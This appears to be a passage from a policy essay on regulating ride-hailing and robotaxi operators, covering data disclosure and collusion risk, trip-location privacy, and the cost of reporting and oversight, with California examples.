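Publishing prices could help rivals collude by letting them respond to a price cut before it attracts many riders. This harm may be small for fares, because rivals can already request quotes through the app. Live data on idle cars and unmet requests would be more useful to them, since it is hard to collect from outside. The overseer could receive all the data immediately and publish totals by district some weeks later.

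Operators may use the same argument to hide records that would embarrass them. In a dispute over ride-hailing companies' annual reports for 2022 to 2024, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority supported a proposed ruling that the companies had failed to justify keeping most of their trip data secret. It argued that the data would help the public examine discrimination, equal access and congestion. Making companies justify each field they want to keep secret, and giving the regulator a deadline to respond, would be better than leaving claims under review for four years.

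Location data is a more serious problem. A trip from a clinic to a house can identify a patient even without a name. Recording census tracts instead of exact locations helps, but if only one robotaxi left a tract at 3 a.m., a neighbour might know who was in it. Empty drives also carry some risk, because they often begin at the last passenger's destination. Binns and colleagues removed drivers' names and replaced their identification numbers with codes before analysing the trips. An overseer should do at least that, delete exact locations once the period for investigations has passed, and publish only counts large enough to hide individuals.

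Monitoring also costs money. When the California Public Utilities Commission considered requiring monthly reports, Cruise said it would have to hire staff and divert others from improving its service, and the commission settled on quarterly reports. It also exempted companies in its pilot program that made 300 trips or fewer a quarter from the most detailed reporting. Other overseers could sensibly copy that exemption.

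Storage would be a minor part of the cost. One status record every three minutes for 1,200 cars makes 576,000 records a day, or about 60 megabytes at 100 bytes each. Chen and colleagues had to collect nearly a terabyte over four weeks to watch small parts of two cities from outside. It would cost more to employ people who can rerun the software and question the operator about the results. A fee of five cents on each of Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California would raise about $930,000 a year, which could pay for a small team.
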